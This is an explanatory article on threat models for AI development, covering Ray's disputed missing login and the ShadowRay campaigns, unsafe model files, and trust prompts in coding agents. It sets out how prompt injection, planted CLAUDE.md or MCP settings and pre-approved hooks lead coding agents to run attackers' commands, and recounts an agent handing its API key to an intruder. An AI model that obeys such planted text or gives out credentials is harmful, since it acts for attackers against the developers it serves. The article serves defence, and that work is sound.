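# Threat models for AI development environments, from local development to global deployment

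## What a threat model is, and the stages an AI system passes through

A threat model describes what a system must protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and what its designers assume is safe. Security engineers write one to decide which dangers to defend against and which to leave aside. The practice is older than modern AI and applies to any computer system, including an AI development environment. Such an environment consists of the laptops, computing clusters, build systems and test environments where people make models and AI products, along with the AI programs that now do part of the work.

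Most tools in these environments assume that whoever operates them is an authorised developer who intends everything the tools run. This trusted-developer assumption is often reasonable on a personal machine that holds little of value. It becomes less reasonable as more people, programs and organisations gain access to the same model, and a written threat model helps show where it fails.

### The parts of a threat model

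*Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) gave an early and still useful definition of a threat model from internet engineering: a description of the capabilities that designers assume an attacker can use against a resource. A threat model identifies the threats of concern and explicitly rules others out of scope. The paper's model of the internet assumes that the attacker has almost complete control of the channel between two computers, but that nobody has compromised the computers themselves. It makes the second assumption because protecting a conversation is extraordinarily difficult when one end is already compromised.

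Later guides break the description into parts. MDN's *Threat modeling*, written for web developers, covers assets (the things an attacker wants), adversaries, trust boundaries and the assumptions a team makes about components that others maintain. To illustrate these parts, suppose a developer at a software company downloads a public language model and fine-tunes it on a laptop. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a narrower set of examples, in this case several thousand of the company's customer support conversations.

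The assets include the conversations, with their names and complaints, the model weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, and the laptop's access keys to the company's code repository and cloud account. The keys are easy to forget because they have nothing to do with the model, but they may well be worth more to a thief than everything else on the disk.

Plausible adversaries include a thief who steals the laptop and a stranger who publishes a doctored copy of the model under a convincing name. They have different capabilities, so they require different defences. Disk encryption helps against the thief, who has the machine but may not have the password. The stranger can only upload the file and wait for the developer to open it, but if the developer does so on an unlocked machine, disk encryption doesn't help.

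A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parties that are trusted to different degrees. The laptop has several, probably more than its owner would list: the model download, every software package the training script installs, any web page an AI assistant reads while helping, and the upload of the finished weights to company storage. The developer also assumes that the operating system is sound, that the download site delivers what the publisher uploaded, and that nobody else is issuing commands under the developer's name.

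Two recent threat models show how much depends on this last part. Both cover coding agents, which are AI systems that read and edit files and run commands to do programming work. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) treats the agent, any instructions injected into it and any code it produces as untrusted. It trusts the host machine and the container software that isolates the agent, so escape from the container is out of scope. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) assumes a developer with no specialist security knowledge who lets the agent run in its fully permissive mode. A defence that is sound under the Terok assumptions could be useless to this developer, who may never start a container.

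Sources differ somewhat on how much a threat model should say about attackers. MDN includes the question of who would want to attack a system, but advises against modelling those people in detail because doing so can bias the analysis. Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, warns against focusing too much on adversaries, assets or techniques. For AI there is a good case for starting with the assets, which Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), of Intel, make in *Threat Modeling for AI*. They identify eight types of AI asset, including datasets, model parameters, inputs and validation results, and grade what an attacker can do to each. Reading an asset, for example, ranges from inspecting all of it, through seeing a part or inferring its properties indirectly, to observing only whether and how often a system uses it.

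Their method also traces how power over one asset gives an attacker power, usually weaker, over the next. An attacker who can change a training dataset at will gains influence over the model trained on it. In the laptop case, anyone who can edit a public dataset that the developer mixes with the support conversations has some influence over the finished weights, even without access to the laptop.

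### How AI development differs from ordinary software development

In ordinary software development, programmers test with invented records and keep the real ones in the live system. *Development-time threats*, part of the AI guidance from the security nonprofit OWASP, points out that a model has to learn from real data, which is typically sensitive. The standard practice of separating development from production therefore solves only part of the problem, because the sensitive data is in the development environment. OWASP recommends dividing that environment itself, so that only the people who work directly with the data can access it.

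The developer with the laptop may also run a stranger's code just by opening the downloaded model, because some common model formats let a file run code when a program loads it. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories, describes how attackers used Python's pickle format in this way. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024, and were still finding models that exploited the same weakness a year later. The software library Keras added a safe mode to block a similar attack, but to stay compatible with older files, it continued to load them through the older, vulnerable code.

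A model's weights are also valuable before any product exists. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, argues that testing before release suits cars and toys, where the main risk falls on the customer, but does little about theft. It also notes that a company can end the risk from using a model by withdrawing it from public service or telling staff to stop using it, but stopping a training run leaves weights that are still worth stealing. How much this matters depends on what the model can do. The support model on the laptop would interest a competitor at most, while the weights of a model that can break into computer networks are dangerous from the day they exist.

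The newest difference is that people now work alongside coding agents. According to *AgentBouncer* (2026), an agent usually runs on the user's own machine, in a container or on a CI runner (a machine that automatically builds and tests proposed changes). It has broad privileges to read and write files, execute code and send network requests, and it can easily access passwords and keys. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) observes that agents also sign in to outside services with the same secrets that people use, which leaves a service little means of distinguishing an agent from a person.

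Coding agents act on instructions in the text they read, and they cannot reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from malicious ones hidden in a file or web page. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) classes the result as a confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate privileges uses them for someone who has none. Rescorla and Korver could assume that the machines at both ends were sound and concentrate on the connection between them. With a coding agent, the problem starts on one of those machines, and a command may not be the developer's choice even when an authorised developer is at the keyboard.

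### The four stages

AI work can be divided into four stages by who can reach the system. This is more useful for deciding whom to trust than dividing the work by activity, such as data collection, training and maintenance, as published lifecycle guidance tends to do. In local development, one developer works on a personal machine or a private cloud machine. In shared development, the work moves to common clusters, automated build systems and test environments that many people and programs use. In staged deployment, the model is opened to a limited group, first employees and then selected outside partners. In global deployment, it becomes available to the general public, as a service or as downloadable weights.

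| Stage | Who can act on the system | What they can reach | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local development | One developer and that developer's coding agents; indirectly, the authors of downloaded files and packages | The files, keys and accounts on one machine | The developer, the employer and the people whose data is on the machine |
| Shared development | Many engineers, automated jobs and agents; sometimes outsiders who propose code changes | Common datasets, weights in training, build secrets and colleagues' work | The whole organisation and users of the software it builds; the public, if a thief takes a dangerous model |
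| Staged deployment | Employees, then partners' staff and systems | The working model, sometimes without its public safeguards, and the internal systems connected to it | The developer, the partners and their customers, and outsiders whom misuse or a malfunction harms |
| Global deployment | Anyone with an account, or anyone with suitable hardware if the weights are public | The service and its connected tools, or the weights themselves | Users, and people who have never used the system |

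The last column is easy to neglect. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, tells designers to consider how a technology could harm non-users as well as users. On the laptop, the person taking a risk also bears much of the harm, which is one reason to let that person decide, but a member of the public who is defrauded with a released model had no part in deciding to take the risk.

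Developers deploy AI systems in stages partly so they can learn about them before more people gain access. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes staged deployment as a gradual increase in access, during which developers watch for unexpected uses and adjust their safeguards. The first stage, internal use, is the least visible to outsiders. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies have become more open about external releases, but far less is known about how they decide to deploy a model internally.

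Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, went through both halves of the stage. Its developer, Anthropic, checked it for unwanted behaviour before deploying it internally, and the system card includes this alignment assessment. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic then withheld the model from general sale and formed a consortium, Project Glasswing, to strengthen existing code against such abilities.

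A developer can deploy a model globally through an interface it controls or by releasing the weights for download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier work on this choice by the researchers Solaiman and Shevlane. Solaiman placed releases on a gradient from fully closed to fully open, where each step towards openness gives up some control. Shevlane's "structured access" means offering a model through such an interface, so that the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. The developer loses all three powers over any copy run from downloaded weights.

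### Access control, monitoring and isolation

The defences at every stage serve three separate functions. Access control determines who may act and on what, monitoring determines whether anyone notices when something goes wrong, and isolation limits how far the damage spreads.

The main principle of access control is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, contains the standard statement of the principle. Their chief reason for it was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. The fine-tuning script on the laptop needs to read the conversations, use the processor and write the new weights. It does not need the keys to the company's cloud account,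 but on most laptops it could read them, because a program ordinarily runs with all the access of the person who starts it.

Saltzer and Schroeder were doubtful about relying on monitoring alone. If a flimsy filing cabinet has an unbreakable padlock, a thief has to damage the cabinet to get in, and the next person to use it will see the damage. But a clever intruder on a computer can undo the damage and erase the record of it. Logs are therefore most useful when they are stored where the intruder cannot reach them.

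Complete isolation separates users into compartments with no flow of information or control between them. A looser form, which Saltzer and Schroeder call confinement, suits AI work better because it lets a borrowed program use data but not release it. A developer wants roughly this from a downloaded model that has to read private conversations. However, *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* warns that a sandbox, which restricts the files, networks and processes a program can reach, may protect the machine but still leave an agent free to misuse remote services through credentials it legitimately holds.

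A break-in disclosed by METR (2026) shows that the three functions can separate. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine, reachable from the internet behind a Google login. The AI-written application had a flaw that silently switched off the login. An attacker found the site, asked an agent for its API key (the secret that lets a program use a paid model service), and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000.

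Access control had failed open. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to deny access by default to avoid this outcome, since a mistake that lets people in can go unnoticed in normal use. Monitoring also failed, because METR's staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages, their dashboard did not show everyone the requests that hit usage limits, and the free credits came with no spending cap. Isolation held, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data or unreleased models. METR found no compromise beyond the one key.

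That machine also fits two rows of the table. It was one person's private workspace, which is local development, but its login page was reachable from the whole internet. Stages often overlap like this in real projects. A company may serve one model to the public while partners try its successor and engineers train a third. Those engineers may be using the unreleased successor to write their training code. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a developer may keep a model for its own exclusive use throughout the model's lifetime, so some models never move to a later stage.

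Projects also return to earlier stages. Developers retrain released models on data from real use, and Smith and Ingram warn that attackers can add poisoned examples to that data, which gives members of the public a small influence over the next training run. It is therefore better to assign a stage to each component than to the whole project, based on the widest group that can affect that component. W3C asks designers to revise a threat model whenever a system gains or changes a function. In AI development, a change of audience is an equally good reason to revise it, even if the code stays the same.

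## How local tools come to trust the developer

Most development tools add no security check beyond the laptop's login. A developer who has already logged in gains little by typing another password before every training run, but the tool still has no check of its own after someone moves it to a server that a hundred people can reach.

### Logins, local addresses and model files

The assumption is clearest in interfaces that require no login. Many AI tools accept work from people and other programs through a web page or programming interface, and some accept it from anyone who can connect. Langflow, a popular open-source tool for assembling AI agents on screen, had an interface that ran code from requests without a login or a sandbox. According to Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns*, attackers began scanning for vulnerable copies about 20 hours after an advisory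 described the flaw on 17 March 2026. About four hours later, they were collecting configuration and database files.

Some tools have no login and instead listen only on the loopback address, which a computer uses to send messages to itself, so other machines cannot connect. But any program on the same machine can send commands to that address, just as the developer can, including another user's scripts, a coding agent, or a browser showing a stranger's web page. Changing one setting also opens the service to the whole network, and developers do this for ordinary reasons, such as reaching a program inside a container.

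Model files can depend on the same trust. Python's pickle format, which attackers used for the malicious models on Hugging Face, stores a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and loading the file carries out those steps. A step can call a function by name, with arguments that the file supplies. This is convenient for developers reopening their own work, because pickle can store almost anything, including the state of an unfinished training run. But a stranger's file can start any program that the developer could start.

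The safetensors format avoids this because its files contain no instructions for the loader to carry out. Each file opens with a header that lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The numbers follow, and the loader copies them into memory. The format holds little except weights, so the code that defines the model's structure has to come from somewhere else. A developer who downloads that code along with the weights is trusting its author as much as before. A model stored in a safe format can also be unsafe, since someone may have trained it to misbehave.

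### Ray's trust model

Ray is an open-source framework, developed mainly by the company Anyscale, for spreading Python and AI work over a cluster of machines. It makes a good case study because it runs on both a laptop and a large cluster with much the same assumptions.

Developers work with a Ray cluster through three services: the Dashboard for inspecting it, Jobs for submitting work, and Client for interactive use from another computer. According to the Ray project's *Security* guidance, anyone who can connect to these services can run any code on the cluster. They can submit the code as a job or hide it in a Python object. The second method works because Ray relies heavily on cloudpickle to package objects, and cloudpickle, like the related pickle format, can run code when an object is loaded.

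According to Ray's guidance, its security depends on a safe network and trusted code. An intruder can use Ray to install tools as easily as a developer can use it to run an experiment. Ray can run many jobs on one cluster, but it does not isolate them from each other and has no access controls to separate developers, so teams that need separation must run separate clusters.

Ray divides the responsibility for meeting these conditions among three roles. Developers write the code and decide which applications to keep apart. Platform providers supply the machines, secure the network and keep those applications apart. Users see only the output of the finished application. One person usually fills all three roles on a laptop, but in a company they belong to different people, and a developer may well assume that the platform team has secured the network when nobody has.

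### The four premises

The trusted-developer assumption combines four premises, and each can fail without the others:

1. Only the developer can reach the tool.
2. The developer intends every command that the tool runs.
3. The developer may already use everything that the tool can reach.
4. Any harm stays local, and the developer can undo it.

If all four are true, a login adds almost nothing, because it would only admit the same person, who gains no new power from the tool and bears the consequences of any mistake.

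They can all be true at once. Suppose a student is learning Ray on a laptop that nobody else uses. Ray listens on the loopback address, the student wrote the script, the data is a public collection of photographs, the machine holds no company keys, and there is a backup. No browser page or other program can send Ray commands. A bad command might then take the student an afternoon to recover from, and much effort to prevent it would be hard to justify.

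If the developer's files were the customer support conversations from the earlier example instead of photographs, the last premise would fail, even if the other three still held. The developer can restore deleted files from the backup, but the backup can't undo someone else copying a conversation.

The assumption that developers intend what their tools run is less reliable when they use coding agents or packages they have not read. Some code editors show a workspace trust prompt before running what a project folder specifies, but one click to trust the folder is weak evidence that the developer intended everything inside it.

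The assumption that developers already have whatever access their tools have usually holds on a laptop, where tools run under the developer's own account. It is more likely to fail in the cloud, where a cluster's own credentials may grant more access than the people who submit jobs to it have.

### Is a missing login a vulnerability?

In November 2023, security researchers published five flaws in Ray as CVEs, which are numbered entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. One, CVE-2023-48022, was Ray's lack of a login. Anyscale fixed the other four by the end of the month but disputed this one, and the disagreement depends on the premises above.

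Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) starts from Ray's purpose, which is to run whatever code its users send. The company had just fixed a bug that let a malformed web request run code through the dashboard. But anyone able to send that request could also have run the same code through the dashboard's intended features, so the bug gave them no additional privilege. Anyscale places the security boundary outside the cluster and makes the owner responsible for keeping untrusted machines from connecting. On this view, the lack of a login inside the boundary is neither a vulnerability nor a bug.

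Anyscale had considered adding a login but held back, partly because it feared that users would rely on it too much and leave their clusters less secure than they thought. It still accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and promised to add authentication as an extra layer of defence.

The security firm Bishop Fox (2023), which had reported the problem to Anyscale on 28 August, rated it critical because someone with no account could submit and delete jobs, read stored data and take control of every machine in the cluster. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, the intruder could also try to obtain the cluster's credentials, which by default gave full permissions over Amazon's virtual machines and storage. Another researcher, Bryce Bearchell, had submitted two reports of the same behaviour to a bug-reporting platform, which closed them because Anyscale considered it intended.

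Bishop Fox also objected that Ray could not give people different permissions, which is a problem even when no outsider can connect. An administrator could turn on Ray's optional certificate checks, which let machines prove their identity, but still could not let a colleague look at the dashboard without also letting them run things.

Both sides agree that anyone who can connect can run code, but they disagree about whether being able to connect amounts to having permission. Anyscale's argument works well for the malformed request, where it compares two things that the same person can do. It is weaker for the missing login, because it assumes that everyone who can send a request is entitled to, and most software uses a login to establish that. Anyscale is right about clusters set up as the documentation instructs, where the owner has established it by other means, but if someone has left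 a cluster open, nobody has established that the people who can connect are entitled to.

The cloud credentials weaken the argument even in a well-run cluster, because an employee who is allowed to run experiments but not to administer the company's cloud account would gain a great deal from them. Anyscale could fairly reply that the owner should have given the cluster narrower credentials, although the broad ones were the default.

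The matter remains unsettled in the public record. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the missing login's severity at 9.8 out of 10, but marks it as disputed and includes the vendor's position. Both sides also have a commercial interest. Anyscale offers a hosted version of Ray that handles authentication for its customers, and several of the critics work for security companies.

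### The ShadowRay campaigns

Attackers were using open Ray clusters before the argument became public. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, dates the first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024. The campaign began about two months before the CVE appeared. The attackers had little need for the CVE because the documentation already described Ray as a way to run code on other machines. The victims included organisations in education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceuticals.

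Oligo Security, which disclosed the campaign in March 2024, found that attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months. Many of the machines kept a command history, which could contain passwords and keys for production systems. For those machines' owners, the assumption that harm stays local was wrong, as was the assumption about who could connect.

In early November 2025 the same firm found a second campaign, by different attackers. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, suggest it may have been active since September 2024. The attackers submitted jobs through the dashboard's open interface, then used Ray's scheduling to run their software on every machine in a cluster. They mainly mined cryptocurrency, but they also had tools for stealing data. To avoid attention, they used only about 60 per cent of the available processors, and on one cluster Ray's dashboard showed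 the graphics processors as idle while the mining software was using them. The code-hosting site GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and within five days they were operating from GitHub.

Lumelsky and Elbaz count more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The number of victims is smaller. They had confirmed only some of the servers as vulnerable or already compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers.

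The attackers used Ray's features as designed, and they could not have reached a cluster on a closed network, as Anyscale had argued. But two years of warnings did not keep large numbers of clusters off the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz partly blame the assumption that users would secure their own clusters. They also note that the dispute left security teams able to detect CVE-2023-48022 on their systems but without a corrected version to install. Nobody can know how many owners of exposed clusters would have switched off a login if Ray had come with one, but they would have had to do so deliberately, and many of them probably did not know that their clusters were open.

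### When a web page can reach the laptop

CVE-2025-62593, a flaw published on 26 November 2025, let an outsider reach Ray even when a developer ran it alone on a laptop. Anyscale's position seems safest in that setting, where network exposure would hardly seem to be a concern.

A browser runs on the developer's machine, so it can connect to local services. To stop web pages from sending commands to Ray, Ray's developers made it reject requests whose User-Agent header identified a browser. In Firefox and Safari, however, a script on a page can change that header. Attackers could combine this with DNS rebinding, in which a hostile site changes the IP address behind its domain name so that the browser treats a local service as part of the site. If a developer opened a malicious page or saw a malicious advertisement, an attacker could run commands on the developer's machine.

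OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), which contains the researchers' advisory, attributes the vulnerability to Anyscale's long-standing decision not to include authentication. It also describes the browser as a confused deputy that an attacker could direct at Ray clusters inside a company's private network. This seriously weakens any defence that relies on the network alone, because employees' browsers are already inside it.

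Unlike in 2023, Anyscale did not dispute this flaw. Version 2.52.0, released the same day, replaced the label check with proper controls on which sites could send requests. Nobody's definition of the security boundary treats a web page as an authorised user, so a page that can run code has gained a privilege.

The fix was incomplete. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026) describes a related flaw from February 2026 that let a web page delete jobs or shut down running services. The dashboard blocked browser requests to submit or change things, but not requests to delete them. Version 2.54.0 corrected the flaw.

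Attackers were still finding old copies of Ray months later. On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2025-62593 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* reported that US federal agencies had three days to deal with it. The listing confirms that attacks took place, but not how many there were.

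In Anyscale's response, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, Saglam (2026) accepted the listing as accurate and urged users to upgrade. He also recommended authentication on development machines as well as in production, since local development was where attackers could exploit the flaw. A hostile web page cannot read or guess the secret that authentication requires, so the attack fails even if it reaches Ray. Saglam still advised owners to keep a tight network boundary, because every machine inside it is in effect authorised to submit work.

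### Whether Ray now requires authentication

Ray 2.52.0 also added the login that Anyscale had promised two years earlier. It uses a token, a secret string that every machine in the cluster and everyone who connects to it must have. In *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, Saglam (2025) conceded that relying on the network had been enough for trusted environments but was not ideal for shared or cloud-hosted ones. Saglam called the feature "opt-out", but Ray shipped with it switched off.

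That choice led to another dispute. GitLab's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) records the complaint, published on 27 November, that leaving the new authentication off by default was insecure. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the catalogue's administrators withdrew the entry on 2 December because it did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. They later added that it conflicted with CVE-2023-48022. The first reason favours Anyscale, since what counts as a flaw then depends on the vendor's stated threat model. The second leaves the original, disputed entry in place.

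Ray's developers have since turned authentication on by default for local clusters, in version 2.59, and plan to extend this to all clusters from version 2.61. In late October 2026, pepy.tech's download statistics page, *ray*, still listed 2.59.0 as the newest release.

| Ray version | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | Ray has no token authentication |
| 2.52.0 (26 November 2025) to 2.58 | Token authentication is available, but the developer has to turn it on |
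| 2.59 (2 October 2026) | A script that starts a new local cluster creates a token and uses it. The separate command for starting a cluster's main machine uses a token if one exists, and otherwise starts without authentication and displays a warning |
| 2.61 | Every cluster requires a token unless the owner opts out, and the main machine will not start without one |

In the newest version of Ray, authentication is on by default for a developer who starts it from a script on a laptop. For a company's cluster, the default depends on the version and how the cluster is started. Many teams will also be running older versions. Versions 2.53 to 2.58, which leave authentication off, made up just over half of the downloads that pepy.tech counted over the preceding quarter. Automated systems account for some of these downloads, so the figure is only a rough guide to what people run.

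The token's limits partly justify Anyscale's old worry about false confidence. The token never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the owner adds encryption. Everyone on a cluster shares the same token, so the owner cannot use it to give a colleague read-only access or keep two teams' jobs apart. On a developer's machine, Ray stores it by default in an ordinary file, on the assumption that the machine has one user or that its users trust each other. A malicious package or a misled coding agent running under the developer's account can open that file, although a web page cannot.

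## How untrusted files and packages gain the developer's privileges

Part of the trusted-developer assumption is that the developer intends every command the tools run. This can be false even on a laptop that no outsider can connect to. Developers often download other people's files, and many of those files contain instructions for the tools that open them. An attacker who writes such a file doesn't need to connect to the laptop, because the developer downloads the file and starts the tool, which then follows the attacker's instructions with the developer's access.

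Suppose the developer with the customer support conversations downloads a stranger's project for cleaning up training data and opens it in a coding agent. The agent reads the project's settings, which name a helper program, and starts it. The helper reads the conversations and the cloud keys, even though neither is in the project folder, and sends copies to a server over an ordinary web connection. The operating system allows this because the helper runs under the developer's account, even though the developer never typed a command to read the keys.

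Attackers already use this route. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes a campaign called Contagious Interview, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. The developers' code editors then ran a task defined in the project. In attacks that Microsoft analysed, the malicious code instead sat inside what looked like a standard software library and ran later, when the developer started the application.

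### Confused deputies and prompt injection

The coding agent in this example is a confused deputy because it uses the developer's privileges on behalf of the stranger who wrote the project. The classic case is a compiler that had permission to write to the directory where a company kept its billing records. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The system checked only the compiler's permission, even though the user had chosen the file name. A coding agent can likewise use the developer's permissions to carry out a request that came from a downloaded file.

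The file can do this through the agent's settings, as in the example, or through the text that the model reads, which is called prompt injection. Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's request, the tool's standing instructions and the contents of any files it opens as one sequence of text. The tool can label the parts, and training can teach the model to take the labels into account, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions planted in a file. If the agent can run commands, whoever planted the text has some influence over which commands it runs, and the damage depends on what the agent can access.

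Some project files are meant to give coding agents instructions. Teams use files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md to record how a project works, for example which tests to run. According to *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the AI security research firm Mindgard, coding agents load these files directly into the model's standing instructions. Anyone who can edit such a file can therefore give the agent instructions without disguising them as data.

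Prompt injection is unreliable for the attacker because the model may ignore the planted text or point it out to the developer. A setting that starts a program works every time because it does not involve the model, so better model training would not stop it. An attacker can also combine the two methods, using project settings to approve particular actions in advance so that the agent takes them without asking the developer. The model still has to decide to take those actions, but planted text could lead it to do so.

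At least one criminal group, which Google's threat researchers track as UNC6780, deliberately targets these files. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that the group's malware adds or changes files in the hidden folders where coding assistants keep their project settings. Developers rarely look there or notice a new file. Datadog Security Labs also cites three malicious packages that installed commands for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run whenever someone reopened an affected project.

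### What a trust prompt authorises

Many editors and agents show a workspace trust prompt when someone opens an unfamiliar folder, to try to ensure that its code runs only if the developer intends it to. The idea is sound because developers often need to read code they would not want to run.

A single approval, however, may allow hooks (commands that an agent runs at set moments, such as the start of a session), editor tasks, and changes to the environment in which other programs run. It may also allow servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Some MCP servers are remote services, but a local one is a program that the agent starts on the developer's machine.

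Utevsky's *TrustFall*, published by the security firm Adversa AI in May 2026, compared the prompts of four command-line coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. All four started the project's MCP servers as soon as the developer accepted the prompt, but they differed in how much they disclosed beforehand.

| Agent | Does the prompt mention MCP servers? | Does it list them? | Default answer |
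|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

The default was always to trust, so pressing Enter once was enough to start the servers. They ran as ordinary programs outside any sandbox, with all the developer's privileges, and could read files from other projects. They started before the model had done anything. A project could include settings that approved its own servers, so no further question appeared.

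Claude Code used to warn developers that the project's MCP file could execute code, and let them trust the folder with MCP servers switched off. Version 2.1 replaced this with a general question: "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" The new prompt mentioned that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but an MCP server can read any file that the developer can.

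Anthropic reviewed the report and declined it as outside its threat model. According to Utevsky, Anthropic treats the trust prompt as the security boundary for everything a project configures. On this view, a developer who accepts the prompt consents to the whole configuration, including the programs it starts, so a server that starts after acceptance does not cross the boundary. Anthropic had fixed earlier flaws that did cross it, because they took effect before the developer could answer. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution* describes one in which opening a malicious project could send the developer's API key to an attacker before the warning appeared.

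Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but replies that the consent is not informed, because a reasonable person would think "trust this folder" refers to the code inside it and would not expect programs to start at once with access to everything outside it. The report also points to an inconsistency. If a project tries to let Claude Code use its built-in tools without asking, Claude Code shows a separate red warning that defaults to refusal. It shows no such warning before starting a stranger's program, although this gives the attacker more certain control because it doesn't depend on a decision by the model. Anthropic answered that the two settings concern different surfaces, and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them.

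The disagreement resembles the one over Ray's missing login. Anyscale placed its boundary at the edge of the network, and Anthropic places its own at a dialog box. Each vendor's argument is coherent if whoever controls the boundary understands what it lets through. Utevsky has the better case on that point, because Claude Code's earlier prompt and Gemini CLI's current one both show that a tool can display a notice about MCP servers before starting them.

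A fuller prompt would still leave much undisclosed. Gemini CLI lists servers by name, but the project's author chooses the names and can give a malicious server a harmless-sounding one. Datadog Security Labs also found a route through Claude Code that involved no MCP server, so a prompt listing every server would not have revealed it. Claude Code runs the version-control program Git at startup to learn about a project, and the project's environment settings could make it run a program from the project folder instead of Git. Datadog Security Labs conclude that an attacker needs only one hiding place that a reviewer misses, and they advise developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

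One of Utevsky's proposals, which relies less on what developers notice, is for Claude Code to accept approval of MCP servers only from the developer's own settings or an administrator's, not from files inside the project. Project files could still specify a server but could not approve it. This would help developers who accept the prompt without reading it. It would not help automated build systems, because Anthropic's official tool for running Claude Code unattended there enables a project's MCP servers itself.

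### Approvals that outlast what the developer approved

A developer who inspects every file before accepting the prompt can still be exposed by later changes to the project. Mindgard found that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI kept a folder's approval when its contents changed. If a colleague later altered the command that started an MCP server, the agent ran the new command the next time the developer opened the project, without asking again. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks something once and keeps using it after it may have changed.

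Approval given in January therefore extends to a contractor who joins in July, and to a thief who later steals a colleague's account. Mindgard found the same weakness in nine other kinds of Claude Code project setting. Some could run commands, and others could leak data or plant instructions for the model.

Mindgard reported the behaviour to all three companies in February 2026, and none accepted it as a vulnerability. Anthropic argued that trusting a workspace means trusting its contents even as they change, and that developers should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI made a similar argument and added that repeated prompts could cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts and accept everything. Google classed the behaviour as intended.

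Code review is a weak answer here, as Mindgard argues, because a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a settings file within a forty-file change, or may not know that the file starts a program. Approval fatigue is a better objection to prompting developers again when these settings change. Mindgard replies that the settings rarely change once a project is running, so most developers would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. This is an estimate without counts from real projects, but other tools already prompt again after changes. Microsoft's VS Code does so when the configuration of an MCP server changes. Cursor had a closely related flaw because it tied approval to a server's name and didn't check whether the command behind it had changed. The security firm Check Point made the flaw public in August 2025, and Cursor took 13 days to fix it.

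Mindgard proposes that the agent record a hash of the relevant settings when the developer approves them. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does. The agent would recalculate the hash at each start and, if it differed, show what had changed and who had changed it, then ask for approval again.

OpenAI has since adopted part of this. By August 2026, Codex skipped any new or altered hook until the developer had reviewed its exact definition, according to Datadog Security Labs. The check did not cover scripts that the hook referred to, so an attacker could change a script without changing the hook's definition. It also did not cover MCP servers, which still started as soon as the developer trusted the project.

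One argument for the vendors' position is missing from their replies as Mindgard reports them. Someone who can change a project's settings can often change its tests and source code too, and the developer will probably run those the same day. A new prompt about the settings would not catch malicious code in a test. But a developer chooses when to run the tests and may look at the changes first, whereas a changed setting takes effect as soon as the agent opens.

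### Packages and editor extensions

Packages and extensions usually get even less checking. When a developer installs a package, the package manager may run a script that the package's author supplied, typically to compile something or download a missing part. Most packages also bring in others, whose authors the developer may never have heard of. Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that an editor extension runs with the permissions of the editor and the person using it. Many editors also update extensions automatically, so anyone who gains the ability to publish an update can quickly run code on many machines.

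Some attackers gain that power by building an audience before they add malicious code. ThaiCERT's *Malicious VSX Extension “SleepyDuck” Found* (2025) describes an extension that was harmless when it appeared on 31 October 2025. The next day, once it had 14,000 downloads, its publisher added a program for controlling the victims' machines. Other attackers use a real publisher's credentials. *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (Barbero, 2025) reported that developers had accidentally left publishing tokens in public code, including some for Open VSX, an open marketplace for extensions.

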